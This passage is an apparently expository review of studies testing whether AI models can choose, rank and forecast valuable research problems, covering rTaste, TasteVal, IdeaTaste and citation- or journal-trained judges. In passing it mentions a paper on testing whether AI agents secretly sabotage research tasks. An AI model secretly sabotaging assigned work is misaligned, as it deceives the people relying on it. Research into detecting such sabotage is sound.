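Once the projects were carried out, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. Reviewers may judge a finished paper more harshly than a proposal, but that would have affected both groups. The experts' ideas now had the higher average on every measure, though the differences were not significant when each project counted once. When each of the 181 reviews counted separately, the differences were significant on every measure except novelty, but four or five reviews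 of the same project aren't independent evidence about whose ideas are better. The study therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but doesn't establish that the experts' ideas were better.

Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since scores that are high partly by luck tend to drop when someone scores the same thing again. The 24 model ideas in the second study happened to have high first scores, such as 5.65 for excitement, compared with 5.18 for all 49 ideas that the agent had ranked highest. On these figures, though, luck could explain only about half a point of the fall on any measure.

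### What the reviewers had missed

Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. A second group of reviewers, who saw the results, marked down methods that didn't work. For instance, one of the model's ideas was an elaborate way to make a chatbot more empathetic, but it barely improved on a basic prompt for empathy. The second group also noticed missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measures of success and high running costs, which the first group had rarely mentioned.

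Other problems emerged as soon as the participants began work. One of the model's proposals called for a dataset that does not exist. Six called for human evaluation, which the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. For one of these, a first-round reviewer had praised the plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and a second-round reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six projects did not change the main findings, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the drop.

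The first scores were also poor predictors of the second scores. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the model's ideas and 0.16 among the experts' ideas. For excitement, the correlations were −0.32 and 0.21. With so few projects, none of these figures is clearly different from zero, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any real correlation. Even so, a laboratory that used the first scores to pick the best few of these ideas would have done little or no better than choosing at random.

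Of the four measures, excitement comes closest to importance, because reviewers were asked whether the work would be influential. But after a project is carried out, its excitement score reflects both the value of the question and the success of the method, so a disappointing attempt at an important problem could score the same as a good solution to a dull one.

These findings come from 43 inexpensive projects on prompting, with ideas from a June 2024 model. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one might well propose ideas that hold up better. The finding that experts could not tell from the proposals which ideas would do well is probably more durable.

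### Running the experiments that agents ranked last

The researchers in the second Stanford study carried out ideas that somebody else had already selected. Testing whether an agent selects well also requires results for the options it would have passed over. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, obtained them by running every experiment that a group of agents proposed. Six frontier models worked from seven papers on language processing, all first released in August or September 2026 so that little follow-up work would exist. The procedure for each paper had four steps:

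1. The agent read the paper and its code, searched the literature, and registered five small experiments. Each plan named a hypothesis and a threshold that one statistic had to pass.
2. It estimated the chance that each result would pass its threshold and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were.
3. A separate model implemented each experiment on a single graphics processor, with at most 45 minutes on the machine.
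4. Three models audited the results and ranked the five experiments themselves.

Each model did this once alone and once as a team of four copies, in which two proposed experiments, one criticised them and one made the final selection. One model refused one of the papers when working alone, which left 83 runs and 415 experiments. All but three of the experiments produced a result.

Kanke counted an experiment as sound if most of the auditors found that it followed its plan and gave valid evidence. An experiment counted as valuable if the auditors' median grade for research value was at least 2 out of 3, and as new if neither of two further model judges found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) met all three criteria.

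A second set of labels described the kind of question. Three model reviewers estimated how many of ten researchers in the area would put the idea among their first ten follow-ups to the paper. An idea counted as beyond the paper and non-obvious if at least two reviewers said two researchers or fewer and also thought it went beyond the paper's own claims. Of the 126 such experiments, 73 were among the 194. The table combines the single agents and the teams.

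| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | On a list of obvious follow-ups | Beyond the paper and non-obvious | New direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 16 | 42 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 19 | 42 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 37 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 38 | 13 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 33 | 12 | 1 |
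| All | 415 | 194 | 181 | 126 | 19 |

About two-thirds of the experiments built on the paper, and a quarter checked one of its claims. Only 5% opened a new direction, although the agents had instructions to choose their own questions and use the paper only as inspiration. To identify obvious follow-ups, Kanke had each of the six models list ten experiments from the paper alone, and 44% of the proposals matched something on those lists. Most of these matches counted as new because the papers were weeks old and nobody had yet published the next step. An agent can therefore fill its list with unstudied questions by reading a paper before others have followed it up.

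Different agents also had the same ideas. One paper described a faster way for certain language models to generate text and included an argument that the method was correct. The four larger models, alone and in teams, produced eight sets of proposals for this paper, and all eight began with the same check of that argument.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond a paper, but this doesn't show that they chose better, since the reviewers more often recommended a larger study after experiments by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which stayed closer to the papers. Passing the threshold also meant little, because the agents set their own thresholds. In one case, four runs tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three runs had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while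 the fourth had required 8 points and failed.

### How well the agents ranked their own proposals

The agent's top choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of runs, nearly double the 20% expected from a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the auditors' favourite almost as often, with a difference of only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). In 47% of runs, the agent's top choice was the experiment it had written down first.

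The order in which agents write down ideas seems to reflect familiarity more than judgment, although they may write their best ideas first. Of the experiments written first, 61% were on a list of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those written fifth. Agents' first choices were also more likely than their last choices to pass their thresholds, at 47% against 29%. Auditors gave higher rankings to experiments that passed, mostly because the evidence was clearer. Agents and auditors may therefore have agreed because both favoured experiments with a clear positive result. The first choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

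The agents' forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers had passed scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans forecast about as well, so the agent's own literature search and code reading had made no measurable difference to its forecasts.

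These were general-purpose models, and some developers now train models specifically to choose which candidate to run. The agents also had advance information that all five experiments would run, so a careless ranking carried no penalty. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 per agent, or around $3 each, so a laboratory could skip the ranking and run them all. Good choices matter more for expensive projects, which the study excluded.

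### Who decided what was valuable

Models made every value judgment in *rTaste*, and Kanke did not compare the agents with human researchers, so it is unknown whether people given the same papers would have chosen better or proposed fewer obvious experiments. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test. The auditors caught eight of ten faults that another model had planted in copies of the experiments, and they raised no false alarms on the originals. Because models judge the soundness of proposals so leniently, this result is reassuring about technical errors, but it doesn't show that the auditors can recognise a question worth asking.

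Their verdicts on novelty were especially uncertain. One novelty judge found close earlier work for 28 of the 415 experiments and the other for 117. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for this pair. Kappa was higher, from 0.56 to 0.70, between pairs of auditors judging whether an experiment was valuable.

"Valuable" was also defined narrowly. The instructions reserved the two highest grades for meaningful findings with credible support, but most of the wording concerned the strength of the evidence. The auditors did not see the original paper, which probably made it harder to judge what a finding meant for the field. Later reviewers were asked something much closer to importance, namely who would act or think differently if the research question were clearly answered, with options from "nobody" to people working on several topics. The paper reports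 no results for that item, so 194 cannot be taken as the number of important experiments.

### Solving a given problem

Current models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as choosing problems, designing experiments and learning from the results, but measures only the last two. Its eight benchmark tasks, drawn from AI development, are secret, but the paper describes one task that was not used. The researcher is given about five billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small model. The score is how well that model then predicts good-quality text. The instructions specify the goal and how to measure progress, so the researcher does not have to judge whether the goal is worthwhile.

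The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. This keeps programming skill from affecting the comparison much. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard. The main measure is

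*compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ processor hours the model needed to reach it*

The score used is the final score of the expert or the model, whichever did worse. If the expert finished with a certain score after 40 hours and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its final results also beat the experts', but by a smaller margin, improving on a deliberately weak starting solution 1.14 times as much as the best expert did. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also had multipliers above 1, though their intervals extend below 1. The intervals are wide because there were only eight tasks and results varied enormously between them.

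The best human attempt is a demanding standard, because the model's figure is an average of six attempts per task. The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

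Neither the models nor the experts invented much. A model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a major component missing from the literature. Most of the better submissions combined existing techniques. The experts' submissions were similar, with 72% combining known parts and 8% modifying one, so these tasks may not require invention.

In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to decide for themselves what to measure. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The second figure can't be fairly compared with the experts' results, because the experts knew the scoring method, and with four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. But real research usually lacks a ready-made score, so the normal tasks probably overstate how well models would do at it.

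Opus 5.5 led *TasteVal* but opened no new directions in *rTaste*, where only 10 of its 65 proposals went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra had a lower *TasteVal* multiplier, 1.60, but 42 of its 70 *rTaste* proposals went beyond the paper in this way. The two tests differ in many ways, and a non-obvious question may still be unimportant, but the contrast is a reason not to treat skill at solving an assigned problem as evidence of skill at choosing one.

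That distinction affects forecasts of AI progress. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into an existing forecasting model, the probability that improvements in research taste alone would set off accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that models get better at picking worthwhile problems as fast as they get better at solving them. *TasteVal* does not measure how well models pick problems, and *rTaste* tested its six models only in October 2026, so neither study can show how fast this ability is improving.

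## Whether proposals nobody has pursued are overlooked or weak

Research agents can propose far more projects than researchers will ever take up. An unpursued proposal might be a neglected opportunity or an idea that a specialist would drop after a minute's thought. Carrying out thousands of proposals to find out would be expensive, so several research groups have instead compared agents' proposals with papers published later.

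### Proposals from 2025 and papers from 2026

The largest such comparison, *IdeaTaste*, covers four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. The researchers gathered about 263,000 records of papers published up to the end of 2025 and let agents search only those. Each agent had 20 steps to search, take notes and write one proposal. Some agents chose freely within their area, and others received a topic. A third group saw which tasks and methods had been common in 2025, and a fourth could read other agents' proposals. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with 11,566 papers that came out between January and August 2026.

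For the comparison, a language model reduced each abstract to a contribution type, a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan. Software then found the five proposals most similar to each 2026 paper, and another model judged whether they matched the paper on each part. One paper concerned language models with many "experts", only a few of which fit in a small device's fast memory. Its method was to retrain the component that picks experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts to load from the user's prompt, so its proposal matched the paper only on problem and motivation. Another agent proposed the same kind of retraining as the paper, and its proposal also matched on approach and plan.

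The overall score gives more weight to parts that papers seldom share. If a fraction *p* of the 2026 papers share a part with a similar 2026 paper, that part's weight is −log₂ *p*. In machine learning systems, this makes a matching approach count about two and a half times as much as a matching problem. To set a human level, the researchers compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way. The papers covered 10.5–13.9% of one another's ideas, depending on the area. The agents' proposals covered about 2%, or 18% of the human level.

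The table shows the separate parts for machine learning systems, with agents that had received a topic.

| Part of the idea | Papers matched by another 2026 paper | Papers matched by Llama 4 Scout | Papers matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

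Even among the papers, only 4–7% shared an approach with a similar paper, depending on the area. Published work usually has no counterpart, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that researchers have neglected an idea.

The human level is also a demanding standard because people writing in 2026, unlike the agents, could read each other's work as it came out. Each paper also had thousands of others to match, while most sets of proposals contained 300. Set size doesn't explain much of the difference, though, because sets up to 17 times larger matched only slightly more papers.

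The researchers conclude that agents are better at finding a field's directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. The figures support this only in part. Llama's proposals matched papers on the problem more than 11 times as often as on the approach, but papers also matched one another on the problem seven times as often as on the approach, because an approach is more specific. Even on problems, DeepSeek reached only 6% of the human level. In automated research, DeepSeek agents that could read each other's proposals worked in the same broad areas as the field's papers, but mostly on different problems. Their proposals covered nearly all of the field's common tasks, yet a set of 300 matched the specific problem of only 3% of papers.

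### What reviewers thought of the unmatched proposals

Eleven people with reviewing experience then scored 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which was which. Half of the proposals and half of the papers had a match, in some cases only on the problem. Each document received two reviews.

| Average score out of 100 | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
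|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |

Matched proposals scored 15 points below the papers on expected success, and unmatched proposals scored 26 points below. The researchers therefore describe the unmatched proposals as "weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities".

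That conclusion is too strong. Of these scores, contribution is closest to importance, and it was almost the same for matched and unmatched proposals. The reviewers apparently thought the unmatched proposals would contribute about as much but were less likely to work. Risk is one reason researchers neglect good questions, so a research direction can be both risky and overlooked.

The 7.6-point difference in expected success between matched and unmatched proposals is also smaller than it looks, equivalent to about 6 percentage points in the estimated chance of success. Reviewers chose one of five probability bands, most of them 20 percentage points wide, and each step up a band adds 25 points on the 100-point scale. About a third of the increase from 15 to 26 points came from higher scores for the unmatched papers, which is unrelated to the proposals.

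With only 48 proposals in each group, the difference could partly be luck. If individual scores typically varied by one band and all the reviews were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, which would make it just over two standard errors. Reviews by the same person, or of the same proposal, are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Comparisons with the papers may also be biased because reviewers read the abstracts, and a paper's abstract often reports that the method worked. For example, the abstract of the paper on reusing experts gives a measured speed-up, so reviewers would reasonably give that project a high chance of success. Reviewers also guessed that a proposal was AI-written in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for papers, and may have marked proposals down for it. Neither problem explains why unmatched proposals scored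 lower than matched ones, since both groups are proposals and reviewers guessed AI equally often for each.

The results also depend on the choice of models. None of the six was a frontier model, and several were small or more than a year old. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, matched the largest number of human ideas, but reviewers scored it lowest by far. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet its proposals scored 63.5 for contribution, above the papers' average of 54.0. Without Llama, the proposals' average for contribution rises from 45.3 to 50.8, and most of the gap with the papers disappears. The gap on expected success shrinks only from 20 points to 17.

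Individual scores varied widely. An unmatched proposal for helping a world model sort recurring situations into categories got 75 overall from a reviewer who thought it was a human paper. An unmatched 2026 paper on testing whether AI agents secretly sabotage research tasks got 25 from a reviewer who thought a machine had written it.

Averages are also a poor way to detect rare successes. If 2% of unmatched proposals were excellent overlooked ideas, a random sample of 48 would have a 38% chance of containing none, and one or two would barely change the average. A laboratory searching for neglected opportunities would care mostly about that 2%. The review gives some evidence that the typical unpursued proposal from these models is less likely to work, but very little evidence about whether the best ones are worth finding.

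### A habit of combining things

Many unpursued proposals may come from a tendency that models share. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 ideas from papers at three machine-learning conferences and in *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models each received the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed an idea. Another model sorted all the ideas by the opportunity they addressed and the method they used, with seven categories for each.

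Human researchers aimed to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence in 12.1% of their ideas, compared with 47.1–64.2% for the models. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5–38.7% of the models'. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that earlier work had mixed up.

The researchers measured the overall difference with the total variation distance, which is the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human pattern. For kinds of opportunity, the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a distance of 0.35. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, its share of connecting ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, further from the human pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in the same direction. Giving the two models summaries of the full papers also moved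 them further from the human pattern.

The setup probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The prompt asked models to find gaps across several papers, which encouraged them to connect those papers, although other wordings gave similar results. The human ideas had also passed peer review at selective venues, while the models' ideas had not been screened. Researchers may think of many combinations and discard most of them before writing anything down.

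Connecting topics that nobody has combined can be very valuable, as Swanson's connection was, but most such topics are unrelated. An agent that habitually proposes these combinations can therefore generate an almost unlimited number of unpursued proposals, and their number is not evidence that researchers have overlooked much.

### Forecasting the next papers

Other researchers test directly whether models can predict what a field will study. Success depends heavily on how closely a prediction must match what the field later studies. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) uses a loose standard. Agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the frontier of their field the following year, while human follow-up papers covered 36.5%. The gap was much larger in *IdeaTaste*, which required approaches and plans to agree.

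The effect of vague wording is clearest in IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark from Li, Tang and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026). It covers 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly cut-off dates, or 624 cases. In each case, a model uses earlier papers to write five forecasts. A judge model then scores the ten most similar papers from roughly the next three months, rating agreement on the problem, the method and the specific idea from 0 to 3 each. A forecast counts as correct if a paper scores at least 5 for problem and method combined and at least 2 for the specific idea.

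When GPT-4.1 worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent papers, at least one of its five forecasts came true in 75.6% of cases. For Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, the figure was 95.4%, but its forecasts were also vaguer. A model that saw only the forecasts rated their vagueness from 0 to 12, and Qwen's averaged 6.5 compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1. Vague forecasts came true more often. Across 832 forecasts from several systems, 40.6% of the vaguest came true, compared with 20.5% of the most specific. Qwen kept its lead under a stricter matching rule, but a vague forecast can pass that rule too, so Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the lead came from foresight. People also find such matches hard to judge. In an earlier study, agreement among eight annotators was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.135).

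*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses more practical tasks. Its 500 tasks are divided equally among four kinds: picking the direction that would gain momentum, naming a bottleneck and what removing it would make possible, ranking projects for a team, and choosing where to publish. The systems could consult only papers from before a cut-off date in late 2025. Human experts checked the reference answers, which were derived from later papers. The researchers tested four models alone, with a literature search, and inside three kinds of research agent.

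Agreement with later developments, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.62 for the models alone and 0.64 for the agents. The agents' answers were more persuasive, scoring 0.65 against 0.60 on a measure trained to predict human ratings, and the papers they cited supported their decisions better than those cited by models with a simple search. One agent's project ranking scored 0.892 for its use of evidence but 0.200 for agreement with later developments. The agent had put the evaluation of robots and other embodied agents last because the tools were immature, whereas in the reference answer that gap was the top priority. Requiring agents to check whether their evidence supported the decision raised agreement with later developments slightly, by 0.028.

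A well-referenced argument for studying a neglected question is weak evidence that the question is a good choice. But an agent that disagrees with the reference answer isn't always wrong, since researchers may have worked on the wrong problems.

### Why later research is the wrong standard for neglect

A test that scores proposals by whether they match later research rewards agents for predicting what the field will pursue, whether or not it is valuable. Suppose a field pursues 200 directions, of which 60 are valuable, and neglects 40 other valuable ones. An agent that proposed exactly those 40 would score zero, while one that proposed 40 of the field's 140 poor directions would get a perfect score.

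The people who build these tests mostly recognise the problem. *IdeaTaste* says that low matching does not in itself imply low quality, and it includes the expert review for that reason. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether models can reproduce the ideas of conference papers, accepts that an idea with no match may still be a valid direction. *Reconstruction* (2026), which uses a similar test, describes plans to judge open-ended proposals by novelty, feasibility and real-world impact instead.

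Ranking proposals by where a field is heading could also make neglect worse. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) describes a system that ranks proposals this way, and warns that it could encourage researchers to crowd into popular directions. The system predicted best when a field was already converging on something, which is also when one more project adds the least.

Waiting longer helps when judging ideas that are merely ahead of their time. *HindSight* (2026) compares ideas with papers from the following 30 months, while *IdeaTaste* uses only eight months. However, the model's training data extended six months into the 30-month period, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate.

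Even researchers' own plans are a debatable standard. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on 80 pairs of possible next steps for recent machine-learning projects. In each pair, one step came from the project's authors and the other from a similar paper. The models consistently chose the authors' step in 45–67.5% of pairs and the alternative in 15–36%, and in the rest their choice depended on the order of the options. In a small pilot study, ten people chose the authors' step only 61% of the time. If informed outsiders disagree with the authors this often, a model's disagreement is weak evidence that its judgment is bad.

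### How to test for neglected value

A better test would separate whether an idea is good from whether researchers are likely to pursue it anyway, since matching combines the two. Models can estimate fairly well what researchers will pursue. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) built a network linking researchers with the materials, drugs and properties they had studied. Random paths through the network show which connections researchers could easily make through their own work or their colleagues' work. Using such paths through papers published before 2020, the model listed 50 possible COVID-19 treatments. By the end of 2020, 36–38% of them had reached clinical trials, compared with 10% for a method based on the text of papers. A trial shows that researchers thought of a treatment, not that it worked, so this result measures how well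 the model predicts researchers' choices. Sourati and Evans also use the model to look for promising hypotheses that researchers are unlikely to reach.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, apply the same principle to research on language models. They broke 16,068 papers down into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or an evaluation procedure. One model scores the coherence of a combination, meaning how plausibly its parts could appear together in a paper. Another scores its availability, meaning how close it is to the past work of existing authors. They put both on a common scale and rank combinations by

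*score = 0.3 × coherence − 0.7 × availability*

They applied this to all 3.35 million combinations of three blocks and kept the best 300. A language model wrote these up as ideas, which human reviewers rated as highly on average as those from the strongest competing method. The set was also more varied than the sets produced by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is some evidence that a system can move away from what researchers would naturally propose without a drop in quality. However, neither score measures importance, since a combination can be coherent and unusual but still not worth studying.

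A direct test would carry out such proposals. Experimenters would first discard those that researchers are likely to pursue anyway, along with any that earlier work has answered. The agent would then choose the most valuable of the rest. Researchers who didn't know its choices would carry out random samples of both the chosen and the rejected proposals. Specialists and potential users would judge the results by a standard fixed in advance, such as whether a finding changes a decision they have to make. The agent's skill at finding neglected value would be

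*average value of the chosen projects − average value of the rejected projects*

This score does not depend on the field's later interest. Also scoring projects that human experts chose from the same list would show whether the agent chose better than they did.

Such a test would have to be large, because valuable neglected ideas are probably rare. If 9% of the chosen projects and 3% of the rejected ones proved valuable, experimenters would need about 245 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers in the Stanford study spent 103 hours per project, so all 490 projects would take about 50,000 hours. Agents running small experiments at around $3 each, as in *rTaste*, could complete 490 for about $1,500 plus the cost of judging them, but only for questions that a small experiment can answer.

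## Training models to predict which research will matter

The published record is a cheaper source of evidence, and it contains millions of cases in which researchers built on one paper and ignored another. Several research groups have trained models on that record, hoping the models will learn to recognise valuable work early.

### From comparisons to scores

Many of these models learn from comparisons, because it is easier to say which of two papers is better than to give each one a number. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and assumes that

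*chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)*

Suppose reviewers prefer paper A to paper B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and B to C in 30 of 40. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 6 ÷ 9 is 67% and 3 ÷ 4 is 75%. The model then predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time (6 ÷ 7), although nobody compared them. Only the ratios matter, so 60, 30 and 10 would fit equally well.

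Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on scientists' ratings using this formula, written in terms of the logarithm of each strength. A language model trained this way computes a score from a proposal's text, so it can score proposals that nobody has compared with others. This makes the method attractive for unstudied questions. But a high score means only that the proposal would probably win the kind of comparison used in training, which may not have been about importance.

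### Judges trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked the papers in each pair by citation count. They formed 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics, from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same subject category and about the same time, and the lower-ranked paper had at least eight, and at least 30%, fewer citations than the other.

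Their judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which will have more citations, rather than giving each paper a Bradley–Terry score. In training, it made eight attempts at each pair, and the procedure reinforced the attempts that ended in the right answer.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider differences, of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for the larger of the two main versions, which started from the open model Qwen3-30B.

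| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from after Qwen3-30B's release | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Physics, with training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The judge was as accurate on 2025 papers as on earlier ones, so it had not just memorised which papers became famous. It improved less in fields it had not been trained on. Training on computer science alone raised its accuracy in physics by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 points when the training data included physics. The biology test covered only 160 pairs, and the judge got nine more of them right after training.

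GPT-5.4, which had no special training on citations, scored 81.6% on the main test. That was 1.1 points below the trained judge, a gap that could easily be chance, and in computer science GPT-5.4 led 87.5% to 83.5%. Training on citations therefore brought a small model up to the level of a frontier model, but it doesn't show that citations teach judgment that frontier models lack. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage on older papers, since it could have memorized some of the successful ones.

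Abstracts usually report whether the method worked, so the judge also had information that nobody has when choosing a problem. A fairer test of taste would hide the findings from the judge.

### Judges trained on journals' decisions

Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on how prominent the authors and the journal are. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) instead trained models on an earlier outcome, the journal that accepted each article. They covered eight fields but compared the models with human experts only in management.

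Specialists sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A model converted each article into a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. The researchers trained models on 4,479 pitches labelled with their tier and tested them on 120 others, 30 from each tier, all from articles published after June 2025. Because the tiers were the same size, guessing at random or giving every pitch the same tier would score 25%. The last column of the table shows how far each group got from 25% towards 100%.

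| Who judged the pitches | Correct tier | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% | 46% |
| Journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% | 22% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% | 21% |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% | 15% |
| 11 untuned frontier models, average | 31.1% | 8% |

The editors' majority-vote figure covers only the 89 pitches with a clear winner, while the model's covers all 120. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings, but the small panels probably don't explain the low score, because the junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings per pitch and did no better.

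A more serious problem is that answers were scored against the tier of the journal that published the article, so an editor who recognised a weak idea in a top journal lost a point. The trained model also had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of examples of what each tier publishes, whereas the editors and the frontier models had only a description of the tiers. The result shows that the model predicts journal placement better than editors do, which is a different skill from judging how much a question matters.

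The frontier models' scores were low partly because the models used the scale badly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put 87% of the articles in a single tier. When models only had to pick the higher-tier pitch from a pair, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.2 reached 78.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the management data reached 84.3%, up from 76.0% before training. The lead over frontier models was 6 or 7 points instead of 28.

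The trained models may also have learned to recognise journals by the subjects and phrases common in them. Gong and colleagues tested the models trained on management on the other seven fields, which have different journals. Qwen3-4B fell from 59.2% to 32.4%, and GPT-4.1 from 55.0% to 37.9%, so some of what they had learned applies outside management, but most of it doesn't. Differences in standards between fields may also explain the drop, so a cleaner check would train on some journals in each tier and test on other journals in the same field.

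Such a model could still be useful to a journal editor with many submissions. The 10% of predictions that the models were most confident about averaged 94.6% accuracy across the eight fields. However, Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on journals' decisions may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. An agent looking for overlooked problems would need to avoid that preference.

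### Choosing which experiment to run

Choosing between solutions to a problem that somebody has already set is easier. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) worked with an agent that writes machine-learning code, runs it and tries to improve on its best attempt. Running the code takes far longer than thinking of changes to it, so in their version the agent proposes 15 changes at a time, and a language model compares them in a knockout tournament to decide which one to run.

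This model was not trained on past choices. It read the candidates' plans and code and the scores of earlier attempts. A second version also ran pilot experiments, limited to five minutes, before most choices.

The agent had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 tasks. A score of 0 is the worst result of any agent, and 1 is the best published result. Choosing candidates at random gave an average of 0.684. The model that only read raised this to 0.711, and the one with pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Running all 15 candidates every time and keeping the best, without counting the extra hours, gave 0.748. Reading achieved about 42% of this possible improvement over random choice, and pilot experiments about 70%. Both versions took about 15 hours to match the score that random choice reached in 24 hours.

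Both versions helped, but not reliably. A run with either version beat a run without it on the same task about 59% of the time, and the lower ends of the 95% intervals were barely above 50%. In separate tests on pairs of candidates, models that only read, without running experiments, picked the better one 65–69% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% with five-minute pilot experiments and to 84% with four hours of pilot experiments.

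Each task came with a dataset and a fixed metric, so it was clear what made one candidate better than another, and the agent found out within hours how good its choice had been. Pilot experiments helped because a small run gives an early estimate of the same score. When an agent has to choose a research problem instead, a pilot experiment may show that the problem is tractable, but it can't measure how valuable the answer would be.

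### Crowded topics

Papers on topics with many researchers tend to get more citations, so a judge trained on pairs that mix topics freely could do well just by learning which topics are popular. Matching papers by category and date removes some of this advantage. *LLM4Impact* (2026) instead tries an index that compares a paper's citations with those of other papers in its field.

Because even a narrow category contains both busy and quiet topics, Tong and colleagues also tested their judge on 245 pairs of papers with similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by at least 8 points, so the judge must have learned more than which topics are busy.

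If the pairs are matched more closely, however, the judge compares only papers on the same topic. It may learn which of them will do better, but it learns nothing about whether the topic deserves attention, which a research agent has to decide whenever it chooses a problem. Looser matching lets the judge compare papers across topics, but teaches it to favor popular ones.

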